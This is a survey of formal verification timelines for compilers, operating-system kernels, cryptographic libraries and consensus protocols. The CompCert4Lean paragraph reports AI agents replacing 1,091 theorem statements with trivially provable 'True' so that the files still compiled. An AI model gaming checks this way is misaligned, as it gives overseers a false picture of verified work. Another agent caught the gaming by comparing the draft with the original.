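Translation validation is an alternative to verifying a compiler. After each compilation, a separate program called a validator compares the source with the result. Leroy calls a validator verified if it comes with a proof that, for all S and C,

Validate(S, C) = true ⇒ S ≈ C

where "≈" means that C preserves the behaviour of S. An unverified compiler whose output must pass a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. The cost is that the validator will sometimes reject a correct translation, since no algorithm can decide every case.

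CompCert itself uses this method for the hardest step of register allocation. Choosing registers well is a difficult search problem, but it is easy to check that no two variables needed at the same time share a register. Leroy left the search unverified and proved the checker correct. If the check fails, compilation stops.

For LLVM, researchers took a route that required less work but leaves the compiler unverified, like GCC. Alive2, a tool that Nuno Lopes and colleagues published in 2021, compares a function before and after an optimisation, using an SMT solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. For example, Yang and colleagues observed both GCC and LLVM replacing `x + 1 > x` with "true". This is allowed for signed integers, because the two differ only when x is the largest integer, and C leaves that sum undefined. For unsigned 32-bit integers,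 C defines 4,294,967,295 + 1 as 0, so the comparison is false for that input. A solver would find it and show that the replacement is a bug.

Alive2 needs no human-written proofs and no changes to LLVM. It is very effective at finding bugs in optimisations, but its guarantee is weaker than CompCert's. It unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so it can miss errors that first appear in later iterations, and nobody has proved Alive2 itself correct.

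### CompCert in industry

Engineers have used CompCert to compile flight-control software, according to Ringer and colleagues. Framatome, a French nuclear company, uses it for systems that shut reactors down safely. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes the process. Control engineers draw diagrams of connected function blocks, and a generator turns the diagrams into C. A checker that shares no code with the generator then confirms that every block and connection appears in the C program and that the blocks run in a permitted order. CompCert compiles the program only after this check. Framatome avoids any CompCert extension that lacks a proof.

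The generated programs copy many small data structures, and CompCert compiled these copies into slow code. Its optimisations left the copies unchanged, and unverified code expanded them into instructions at the end. In a research version of CompCert, Berard and Kreckel added an unverified routine that merges neighbouring copies, with a verified checker for each merge. They also replaced the unverified expansion with a proved pass. These changes are meant to speed up the compiled code, and they also shrink the trusted computing base.

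An optimisation can also introduce a timing leak like the one in the sealed-bid example. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) cites proofs that CompCert and an older version of the compiler for the cryptographic language Jasmin preserve protection against such leaks. Nobody has maintained the Jasmin proof, so it doesn't apply to the current compiler.

### Compilers verified with AI in 2026

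AI systems wrote several compiler proofs in 2026. In February, Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described a 7,800-line proof of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. An AI agent wrote the proof in about 96 hours, using a 5,300-line proof of a related pass as a template. Human experts had taken several months to write the template. In a later essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), she explains that she wrote none of the agent's proof but supplied the reasoning in plain language when the agent got stuck.

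*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how an agent supervised by Rinard wrote a whole compiler and its proofs in 34 days. The basic translation is proved correct for all programs. The optimisations instead produce a certificate for each compilation, which a verified checker accepts or rejects, so Rinard could change an optimisation without redoing a proof. The agent also designed the source language, and no outside software depended on it, so Axon resembles the early verified processors more than it resembles CompCert.

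One of Axon's bugs closely resembles CompCert's PowerPC error. The compiler used a processor register that Apple's operating system reserves. A test caught the mistake, but a proof could easily have missed it because the formal model described only the hardware.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing AI agents moved CompCert's verified core from the Rocq proof assistant to Lean in about six weeks. In the first draft, the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing about a compiler. The files still compiled, but other agents found the empty statements by comparing the draft with the original. The finished version proves all 4,908 statements on the project's list. For 18,807 test programs, it produced the same intermediate code as the original CompCert at the normal optimisation level.

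Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent 24 hours of working time in each proof assistant to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. On 29 small programs, running time fell by 11.7% with the Lean version and 2.3% with the Rocq version, compared with the original CompCert. One attempt in each isn't enough to show that Lean is the better setting. But the main practical objection to CompCert has been that the programs it compiles run slowly, because each new optimisation needed a proof that took an expert significant work. Here an agent supplied both the optimisations and the proofs.

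## How long did operating system kernels take?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and every device. It keeps programs from interfering with each other, so an error in the kernel can invalidate a guarantee about any program running on it, even one that a verified compiler produced. Researchers began working towards verified kernels in 1973, and the first realistic one, seL4, came in 2009. That was 16 years after L4, the kernel whose design seL4 builds on.

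### The first attempts

PSOS, the Provably Secure Operating System, was a design for a complete system in 17 layers, with the lowest six in new hardware. Its designers specified the layers formally but did only a few illustrative proofs, and Klein finds it unclear how much of the system was built. Ford Aerospace used the same method for KSOS, the Kernelized Secure Operating System, and its proofs again concerned the design more than the code.

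UCLA Secure Unix got further. Its developers described one kernel at three levels of detail above the Pascal code and set out to prove that each level matched the next, an approach now called refinement. After four to five person-years, they had finished about 90% of the specifications and 20% of the code proofs. They found the code proofs painful and advised others to wait for better tools. In some cases the system was up to ten times slower than ordinary Unix, which they blamed on a simple compiler and the time spent switching between programs.

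In 1989, William Bevier published the first machine-checked proof of a kernel's implementation. His kernel, Kit, had about 300 machine instructions. It shared one processor among a fixed set of tasks, passed one-word messages between them and handled input and output devices. Bevier proved that the tasks behaved as if each had its own processor. But Kit ran on an invented machine, had no virtual memory and could not create new tasks, so it was too simple for general use. For more than a decade afterwards, nobody seriously attempted to verify a larger kernel.

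Two projects of the 2000s show how hard it was to get both a usable kernel and a finished proof. VFiasco started from an existing fast kernel written in C++ and verified little of it. The German project Verisoft designed a whole computer system to be verified, from the processor up to an email program. Its public part took an estimated 30 person-years and came close to a complete proof, but the software ran only on the project's own processor. Klein reports that Verisoft's scientific director considered a hundredfold slowdown acceptable if it made verification easier.

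### A kernel designed for proof

Linux and Windows have file systems, networking and device drivers in the kernel, and their kernels have tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel leaves those services to ordinary programs and keeps only what needs privileged mode, which can be as little as 10,000 lines. The idea dates from about 1970, but programs had to exchange messages for almost every service, and early microkernels passed them slowly. In 1993, Jochen Liedtke's L4 passed messages 10 to 20 times faster than its contemporaries, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*.

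Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein started the seL4 project in Australia in 2004. They could draw on a decade of experience with L4 kernels, which had shown what mechanisms a fast microkernel needs. Their goal was a verified kernel at most 10% slower than the fastest kernel available.

They made several design choices to simplify the proof. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core. It also disables interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a response, while its own code is running. Otherwise an interrupt could arrive between any two instructions, and the proof would have to cover the half-finished state at each point. Some operations, such as destroying an object, would delay interrupts for too long, so the kernel checks for them at a few chosen points during the operation. If it finds one, it abandons the operation in a safe state, handles the interrupt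 and starts the operation again.

Device drivers and the code that decides how much memory each program gets run outside the kernel. For memory, the team therefore had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism for handing it out works, not that programs use it sensibly. The programmers also avoided some features of C, such as calling functions through pointers.

Kernel developers usually work upwards from the hardware, while verifiers prefer to start from an abstract model. The seL4 team compromised by writing a prototype in Haskell, a language whose functions have no hidden side effects. With a hardware simulator, the prototype could run ordinary programs, so the developers could test a design before writing it in C. A tool translated the same prototype into the language of the Isabelle proof assistant, where the verifiers worked on it.

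The team then rewrote the kernel in C by hand. Haskell programs need a run-time system much bigger than the kernel, and automatic translation into C would have missed too many optimizations. The proof covers the C code, so nobody has to trust that the rewriting was done correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe the process in detail in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

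### Three descriptions of one scheduler

The proof connects an abstract specification, an executable specification (the translated prototype) and the C program. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what runs next. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. The executable specification adds a queue for each priority and a rule for choosing from the queues. The C program implements the queues with pointers.

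The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C program refines the executable one, so the C program also refines the abstract specification. Each proof is a simulation like the ones in CompCert, except that it starts from the more detailed system. For every step that system can take, the verifier must find a matching step in the more abstract one.

In a simplified example, the detailed scheduler always runs the first thread in the highest-priority queue. Threads 1 and 2 are ready, with priorities 3 and 5, and thread 3 is waiting for a message. The detailed scheduler picks thread 2. The abstract scheduler may pick thread 1, thread 2 or the idle thread, so a matching step exists. But if thread 3 had stayed in a queue with priority 7, the detailed scheduler would pick it, and no abstract step would match. The proof therefore needs the invariant that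 every thread in a queue is ready to run, and every kernel operation must preserve it.

### Why small changes can be expensive

One of seL4's invariants is that every capability points to a valid object of the right type. A capability is a token that identifies an object, such as a thread or a block of memory, and lists what its holder may do with the object. Programs need a capability for almost every request they make to the kernel.

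Most operations preserve this easily. The difficult case is reusing memory. Suppose a program destroys a thread and the kernel reuses the thread's memory for a page table, which controls what memory a program can access. If a program still held an old capability for the thread, it could ask the kernel to change the thread's saved registers, and the kernel would write the new values into the page table. That could give the program access to another program's memory. To prevent this, seL4 records which capabilities were derived from which, so that it can find and cancel the old ones before reusing the memory. The verifiers also had to prove that these records stay correct.

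*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2010), the team's account of the proof, reports about 80 invariants that every kernel operation must preserve. A new operation needs about 80 proofs, most of them easy, and a new invariant needs a proof for every operation. If the numbers of operations and invariants both grow in proportion to the kernel, the number of proofs grows with the square of its size. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives the same quadratic rule for verification effort. Splitting a system into independent modules can help, but the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

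The cost of a change consequently depends more on how many invariants it disturbs than on how much code it contains:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Effort to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
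| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

Reply capabilities let a program that has received a request answer the sender efficiently. The team added them after finishing the first refinement proof. This change broke important invariants about how the kernel used capabilities, so the verifiers had to revise proofs throughout the kernel.

### What the proof found and what it cost

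The team finished on 29 July 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof left out about 1,200 of these lines, which were start-up code. Including libraries and tool-generated proofs, the proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Donaldson's lower ratio of 19 probably excludes some of that material.

Proving the first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half fixed errors in the design or its algorithms, such as a missing check on a program's input, and the rest made the proof easier. Proving the second refinement exposed 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Most were slips, such as misreading the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The kernel was new and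 little used, so these figures don't show how many bugs years of ordinary testing would have missed.

According to the 2010 paper, the proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Writing the abstract specification, the prototype and the C code took another 30 person-months. Some accounts give a figure of 22 person-years, which probably includes this work. The team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take 6 person-years, since the tools already existed.

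seL4's developers designed its interface along with its proof, as Hunt did for his processors, so it is fair to ask why this kernel should count as realistic. Unlike Hunt's first processor, seL4 ran on widely used hardware. It matched the speed of other L4 kernels, and the team had already moved a version of Linux onto it. The choice of starting year is harder to defend. seL4 kept L4's threads, address spaces and fast messages but changed how programs control memory and access, so the 16 years from 1993 are a rougher figure than CompCert's 17. Counting from the first microkernel ideas of about 1970 gives an upper bound of 39.

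### Seventeen years of further proofs

The 2009 theorem assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. It also did not show that the specification was secure. In 2011 the team proved integrity, meaning that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. In 2013 they proved confidentiality, meaning that in a suitably configured system a program cannot learn another's data without authorisation. That proof does not cover leaks through timing.

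Also in 2013, they used translation validation to remove the compiler from the trusted computing base. Their tool converts the C code and the compiled machine code into a common form, and SMT solvers prove the two equivalent one short stretch at a time. This worked for 32-bit Arm processors but was harder for 64-bit machines because the solvers' search grows exponentially with the size of the numbers. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, reports that the team completed a proof of the C code for 64-bit RISC-V in June 2020 and later extended it to the machine code.

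The proof of a new real-time version of seL4 took far longer than planned. This version lets a system limit how much processor time each task can use, which cars and aircraft need, and it changes large parts of the kernel. *seL4 in Australia*, an account by the kernel's developers, gave early 2020 as the expected date for the proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the proof work, announced the result for RISC-V on 29 June 2026, when the Arm version was still in progress. The delay was partly due to a lack of money. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* describes one stage, covering a framework for about 500 C functions, that depended on a member's donation, and appeals for more funds to finish.

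Sison, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, reports that a new mechanism for preventing timing leaks again broke many of the existing correctness proofs, until the team rethought its approach. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and by 2026 there were well over a million lines of proof, which still applied only to a single core.

Errors were still being found in the unproved parts years later. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a crash that affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm processors, including verified ones. A program could unmap memory, keep the old capability and use it to request maintenance of the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory. The kernel then tried to access an address that was no longer mapped, and crashed. The proof did not rule out this crash because it assumed that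 the kernel used cache operations correctly, an assumption listed in the 2010 paper. The next release followed an audit of other unproved code, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic, an AI company, with reporting several of the problems.

seL4 now runs in national security systems and in electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, beginning with a 2024 model. It had earlier protected an uncrewed helicopter in the American HACMS programme. But building a system on it requires rare expertise, because the kernel provides no file system, network connection or device drivers. Heiser thinks only a highly reusable component can justify the cost of such a proof.

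Size alone doesn't explain why other kernel makers have been slow to follow. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 systems, many of them commercial, designed to isolate programs from one another. All those with a published size had fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

### Several cores

On a multicore processor, two cores can run kernel code at the same time. If each performs ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and an error may appear in only one of them. A lock reduces the problem by letting only one core use a piece of shared data at a time.

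CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, showed in 2016 that a kernel running on several cores at once could be formally verified. Its developers divided about 6,500 lines of C and assembly code into many layers, each with its own specification. They first proved that the locks give one core exclusive use of the data. In the layers above, they could then reason about code holding a lock almost as if it ran alone. A verified compiler based on CompCert ensured that what they proved about the C code also held for the compiled assembly code.

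*seL4 in Australia* describes CertiKOS as simpler and more restricted than seL4, and as sacrificing performance for easier verification. These are the judgements of a rival team, seL4's developers, who also acknowledge that CertiKOS proved multicore verification possible in principle. They have not yet finished a multicore proof of their own.

### Automatic proofs for a restricted kernel

Researchers at the University of Washington asked how much of a kernel an SMT solver could verify with no handwritten proof. Their Hyperkernel, published in 2017, started from xv6, a small teaching version of Unix. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since verified xv6 with AI agents in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026).

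Loops that can run any number of times are hard for a solver to handle, because each extra pass adds to the formula. The researchers therefore redesigned the interface so that every operation finishes within a small fixed number of steps. In ordinary Unix, for example, when a program requests a second reference to an open file, the kernel searches for the lowest free number to give it. In Hyperkernel, the program supplies a number and the kernel only checks that it is free.

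The solver could then check all 50 system calls and similar entry points in about 15 minutes. To make this possible, Hyperkernel ran on a single core, allowed no interrupts during kernel code and had an interface that existing Unix programs could not use unchanged. Its start-up code and some low-level assembly remained outside the proof. Re-verifying the kernel after a change takes very little work, but only if the changed operation still fits those design limits.

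### Hyper-V

Microsoft's Hyper-V is a hypervisor, a kernel that runs whole operating systems side by side. Verisoft's successor project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify it from 2007 to 2010. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C, more than ten times as many as seL4, and ran on several cores. It was also a commercial product, so the verifiers could not redesign it to make the proof easier, as the seL4 team had done with their kernel.

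Researchers annotated a hypervisor's C code and checked it function by function with VCC, a tool built on an SMT solver. They verified parts of the code, but the project ended without a proof of the whole hypervisor. Proving every C function correct would not have been enough, because the hypervisor's correctness also depends on how several cores, their address translation and its assembly code behave together. The researchers were still working out the theory of these interactions after the project ended.

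## How long did cryptographic libraries take?

A cryptographic library provides functions, called primitives, for tasks such as agreeing on a key, encrypting a message or checking a signature. Browsers and messaging apps use these libraries for every secure connection. Most primitives are much smaller than a kernel and have simple inputs and outputs. Verified code for the key-agreement function Curve25519 reached Firefox in 2017, 11 years after the function was published and one year after it became a standard. For ML-KEM, which is meant to resist quantum computers, researchers had verified code ready when the standard appeared in August 2024.

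### Why cryptographic code suits proof

The specification of a primitive is usually a short piece of mathematics. Poly1305, for example, computes a tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. It works modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5, keeping only the remainder after division by that number. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues specify this arithmetic in six lines in their 2017 paper on the verified library HACL*. Fast code for it is much longer, because a 130-bit number doesn't fit into a 64-bit register, but there is no doubt about what the code should compute.

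The code is also fairly small. TweetNaCl, a compact library, has 700 lines of C, and HACL* had about 7,000. The code's control flow is simple because careful programmers guard against timing leaks by never branching on a secret or using one to choose a memory address, so a proof has fewer cases to cover. Standards fix what each function must compute, since two computers can communicate only if both compute the same thing.

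Mistakes in cryptographic code are serious and hard to find by testing. OpenSSL, a widely used library, issued 11 security notices for its core primitives between the start of 2016 and the HACL* paper. Six were for memory errors, three for timing leaks and two for wrong arithmetic. Even an arithmetic error that affects very few inputs can let an attacker recover a private key. In a talk on *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues quote a report that several "doesn't overflow" comments in OpenSSL's code were incorrect, and that the first fix was also wrong.

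### Four separate claims

People who call cryptographic code "verified" may have any of four guarantees in mind:

- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes memory at an invalid location.
- Functional correctness: the code matches the published standard on every input.
- Constant-time execution: the code never branches on a secret, uses one as a memory address or passes one to an instruction whose running time depends on its inputs.
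- Cryptographic security: breaking the scheme is as hard as solving some mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard.

HACL* has proofs of memory safety, functional correctness and constant-time execution. Cryptographic security is a property of the scheme, so it needs a separate proof. Constant-time execution does not rule out every way hardware can leak a secret.

### Curve25519

Daniel Bernstein published Curve25519 in 2006. Two computers can use it to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. The Internet's standards body, the IETF, published a standard for it in January 2016.

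By then researchers had verified parts of two fast assembly-language versions, according to *Efficient Verification of Optimized Code* (2020). Another team wrote a fully verified version in F*, a language with built-in support for proofs, and compiled it to OCaml. OCaml programs tend to be slower than C programs, and their automatic memory management makes timing leaks hard to prevent. For HACL*, the researchers instead used a restricted part of F* that translates directly into readable C. They used an SMT solver for much of the proof.

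Mozilla's *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57* announced in September 2017 that this code had entered a test version of the browser and would ship that November. The verified code performed 19,500 of Curve25519's main operations per second, compared with 15,100 for Firefox's existing code. CompCert's users, by contrast, had to give up some speed. Firefox 60 added two more verified primitives, ChaCha20 and Poly1305.

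Curve25519's lag is one year counting from its standard, and 11 years at most. The longer figure is fairer because the standard described a function that had hardly changed since 2006. Bernstein (2017) largely credited Curve25519's simplicity for the verified code in Firefox. The older curve P-256 appeared in an American standard in 2000, but the first proof of a fast implementation was published in 2019, 19 years later. P-256 is harder to implement, but the two curves' proofs appeared only two years apart, so the arrival of suitable tools probably mattered more than the difference between the curves.

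EverCrypt, published in 2020, combined HACL*'s C code with verified assembly code and chose the fastest version for each processor. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that adopted EverCrypt often kept their own unverified code to choose the version.

### One proof for many primes

The proof for P-256 came from Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates fast arithmetic code from a general proof. Curve25519 works modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and other curves use other primes. Programmers used to write separate code for each prime and processor register size, and verifiers had to repeat their work as well. In one earlier project, multiplication modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19 needed 27 times as many annotations as multiplication modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, although the method was the same.

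A small example shows what such code does. Suppose the modulus is 61, which is 2⁶ − 3, and a register can conveniently hold only small numbers. The program splits each number into two limbs of three bits, so that x = x₀ + 8x₁. Then 45 is 5 + 8·5 and 52 is 4 + 8·6. Multiplying limb by limb gives

45 · 52 = 20 + 8·50 + 64·30

Because 64 is 61 + 3, replacing 64 with 3 doesn't change the remainder modulo 61. The last term becomes 3·30 = 90, which the program adds to the lowest limb:

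(20 + 90) + 8·50 = 110 + 8·50 = 510

Both 510 and the full product, 2,340, leave a remainder of 22 when divided by 61, and the program found the smaller number without dividing. The limbs 110 and 50 are too big for three bits, so the program carries the excess from each limb into the next and again replaces any multiple of 64 with the same multiple of 3. One round gives 27 + 8·7, and a second gives 6 + 8·2, which is 22.

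The general rule is that, for a modulus s − c,

a + s·b and a + c·b leave the same remainder

because they differ by b(s − c), a multiple of the modulus. In the example s is 64 and c is 3. For Curve25519, s is 2²⁵⁵ and c is 19.

Erbsen and colleagues wrote the multiplication method as a general program in the Coq proof assistant and proved it correct for any modulus of this form and any choice of limbs. A user supplies the prime and the register size. Fiat-Crypto then carries out every step that depends only on those choices, which leaves a fixed list of additions, multiplications and shifts. Next, a procedure that is also proved correct works out the largest value each intermediate result can take and picks a register size that will hold it. Fiat-Crypto then prints the list as C.

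For Curve25519 on a 64-bit processor, the generated code uses five limbs of 51 bits. The 13 spare bits in each register let the program do several additions before carrying. On a 32-bit processor, the code uses ten limbs, alternately 26 and 25 bits long, and the same proof covers it. The prime for P-256 has a less convenient form, so Erbsen and colleagues added a second general method and proved that once too. They generated code for 80 primes.

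Google Chrome has used this code since version 65, released in 2018. Erbsen and colleagues estimated in their paper that about half of all secure web connections opened by browsers relied on it. *Fiat Cryptography*, a later set of slides from the project, puts the share at probably over 95%. The guarantee still depends on the C compiler and the step that prints the C code both working correctly, and the compiler could also introduce a timing leak.

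### TLS

TLS is the protocol that secures web connections. A browser and a server use it to choose their primitives, check the server's identity and derive keys. A proof about TLS has to cover whole sequences of messages, any of which an attacker might alter, drop or replay.

The first version of TLS appeared in 1999 and TLS 1.2 in 2008. Researchers published miTLS, a verified implementation, in 2013, 14 years after the first version and five after TLS 1.2. It was a reference implementation, and browsers did not adopt it. *Everest* (Bhargavan, Bond and colleagues, 2017) set out a plan for verified code that could replace the whole of HTTPS, the secure web protocol built on TLS. Firefox took verified primitives from that project but kept its own unverified TLS code.

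Researchers started much earlier with TLS 1.3, analysing drafts from 2015 onwards. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues found that one proposed addition would have let an attacker impersonate a client. The designers could still change the protocol because the standard wasn't final until August 2018. These proofs covered only the protocol's design, so a verified implementation was still needed.

### ML-KEM

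A large quantum computer could break Curve25519 and P-256. In 2016 the American standards agency NIST began a competition for replacements. NIST chose a scheme called Kyber for agreeing on keys and published it as ML-KEM on 13 August 2024 (Schneider-Bensch 2024, *X25519MLKEM768 TLS-Handshake in Bertie*).

In *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024) say that the company Cryspen began implementing ML-KEM in July 2023, before the first official draft of the standard, and updated the code and its specification as the draft changed. In January 2024, before the standard was final, they reported proofs of correctness and constant-time execution.

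On 21 August 2024, eight days after the ML-KEM standard was published, Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues (2024) presented *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V*. The paper contains a machine-checked proof of the scheme's security and two implementations proved correct and constant-time. The lag for ML-KEM is therefore zero. This work supports that figure better than Cryspen's does, because reviewers later found that parts of Cryspen's proof had never been checked.

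Verification also exposed a timing leak that the scheme's designers had missed. One step of ML-KEM divides a secret number by 3,329, and many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others, so code that follows the standard literally may reveal the secret. Cryspen's tool treats every value as secret unless a programmer marks it as public, and rejects code that divides a secret value. It rejected Cryspen's own code, and the team then found the same flaw in the official reference implementation and several others. Bernstein found it independently a few weeks later and named it KyberSlash.

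By 2025 Cryspen's ML-KEM code was in Firefox, Signal and the remote-login program OpenSSH, according to the OpenSSL Conference's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. Apple published its own ML-KEM code with proofs in May 2026. In September, Ho and colleagues reported a proof for the ML-KEM code in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library of Windows. They verified code that Microsoft's engineers had written for production, whereas HACL* and Fiat-Crypto had generated new code. Verifying ML-KEM code may be close to routine, but most of SymCrypt's other algorithms are still unverified C and assembly.

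### A weak scheme with correct code

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition, for digital signatures that quantum computers cannot forge. It had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much better attack than any previously known. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

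HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew how to find one efficiently. The model found one, which cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but restoring their intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) takes this as a sign that NIST's process works, which is reasonable because nobody had deployed the scheme yet.

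A HAWK library with complete proofs of memory safety, functional correctness and constant-time execution would have been just as vulnerable to the attack, because it would have correctly implemented a weak scheme. A proof of cryptographic security gives only limited protection, because it depends on assumptions. The proof for ML-KEM assumes that a particular lattice problem is hard. If someone found a fast way to solve that problem, the proof would still be valid but the scheme would be insecure.

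### Bugs in verified libraries

Most bugs that users have found in verified libraries were in code outside the proofs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) looks back on nine years of HACL*. The developers twice found an error in a specification. More often, users found errors in the unverified C that connects the library to different platforms, which is about 1,800 lines, compared with about 135,000 lines generated from the verified part.

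Libcrux, the newer Cryspen library that contains its ML-KEM code, has a worse record. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. They include:

| Bug | Inside or outside the proof |
|---|---|
| Byte-order error that caused decryption failures in Signal | Outside |
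| Message counter that could return to zero, weakening the encryption | Outside |
| Missing check for unsafe Curve25519 public keys | Outside |
| Two departures from the standard when checking ML-DSA signatures | Outside |
| Wrong rounding constant for ML-KEM | Inside, in the specification |
| Missing conversion step in ML-KEM encryption | Inside, in the specification |
| False statement about the size of 12-bit values | Inside, in a proof |
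| Wrong multiplication rule for ML-DSA | Inside, in the specification |

The wrong rounding constant was a copying mistake. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before dividing. ML-KEM's compression step divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by a power of two, but the specification still added 1,664. When the divisor was 2, decompressing 0 gave 832 instead of 0.

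Bhargavan wrote on 12 February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which reports three of the errors above and calls Cryspen "CE Labs". The two companies were already in a bitter dispute, but the errors are easy to confirm by arithmetic. The running code was correct in all three cases, so Bhargavan was right about the code that users ran. But correct code cannot match a wrong specification, and trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the mismatch. The build system had been accepting the relevant proofs without checking them, while the project's status page listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan also wrote that every change had to pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the slowest proofs.

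Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but Amazon documented the limits of its proofs more clearly and ran the proofs automatically.

Completed proofs do catch serious errors. In code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM, Ho and colleagues found a fault in the check that detects tampered messages. The code combines all the differences between two messages into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1, shifts the result right and keeps the lowest eight bits. A result of 255 means the messages are equal. The programmer had shifted by 8 bits instead of 16, so a combined difference of 65,535 also gave 255, and the check accepted different messages as equal. After the shift was corrected, the proof succeeded automatically. The proof does not cover timing, which Microsoft checks by testing the compiled program.

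## What do the timelines show side by side, counting systems never verified?

For the systems described so far, the first realistic proof came between 0 and 19 years after the interface settled. But most of these systems have been verified, and counting only verified systems makes the wait look shorter because it leaves out waits that haven't ended. Adding four more verified systems gives a median wait of 15 years. Including six well-known unverified systems as well raises the median to 17 years, or to 26 if every wait starts from its earliest defensible date.

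### Consensus protocols

Banks and cloud services keep copies of their data on several servers so that it survives if one fails. A consensus protocol makes the servers carry out the same commands in the same order. With five servers, for example, three must approve a command. Any two groups of three share a server, which stops them from choosing different commands for the same place in the order.

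Leslie Lamport circulated the best-known protocol, Paxos, in 1989 and published it in a journal in 1998. IronFleet, a Microsoft research project, verified a Paxos library in 2015, 17 years after the journal publication and 26 years after Lamport first circulated the protocol. According to *Formalizing Nakamoto-Style Proof of Stake* (2020), the library performs well, and its proof covers safety (the servers never disagree) and liveness (they eventually respond). *On the Significance of Consecutive Ballots in Paxos* (2020) notes that the library also has features that real deployments need, such as discarding old entries from the log of commands. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) estimates the effort at 3.7 person-years, while *S-Bus* (2026) estimates it at more than ten.

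Raft, a simpler protocol, appeared in 2014, and researchers verified it in 2016 using Verdi, a framework for the Coq proof assistant (both dates are from *Trillium*, 2021). The lag is only two years, but this case is weaker than Paxos. Falda points out that the original Verdi work left out adding and removing servers, trimming the log and an important kind of read, all of which production systems need. Widely used Raft libraries, including the one in the cluster manager Kubernetes, still have no published proof of their code, though some of their developers publish formal descriptions of the design.

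The verified systems also had bugs. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) cites a 2017 study that found over a dozen across IronFleet, Verdi and a third verified system, Chapar.

### File systems

A file system has to keep its data consistent even if the power fails halfway through an operation. Moving a file, for example, means removing its name from one directory and adding it to another, and a failure between the two steps could lose the file.

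The usual remedy is a write-ahead log. The file system first writes both changes to a reserved area of the disk, then writes a header that marks them as complete. After a restart, it carries out the logged changes if the header is there and ignores them otherwise. The header fits into one disk sector, which the disk is assumed to write either completely or not at all, so no half-finished state is possible.

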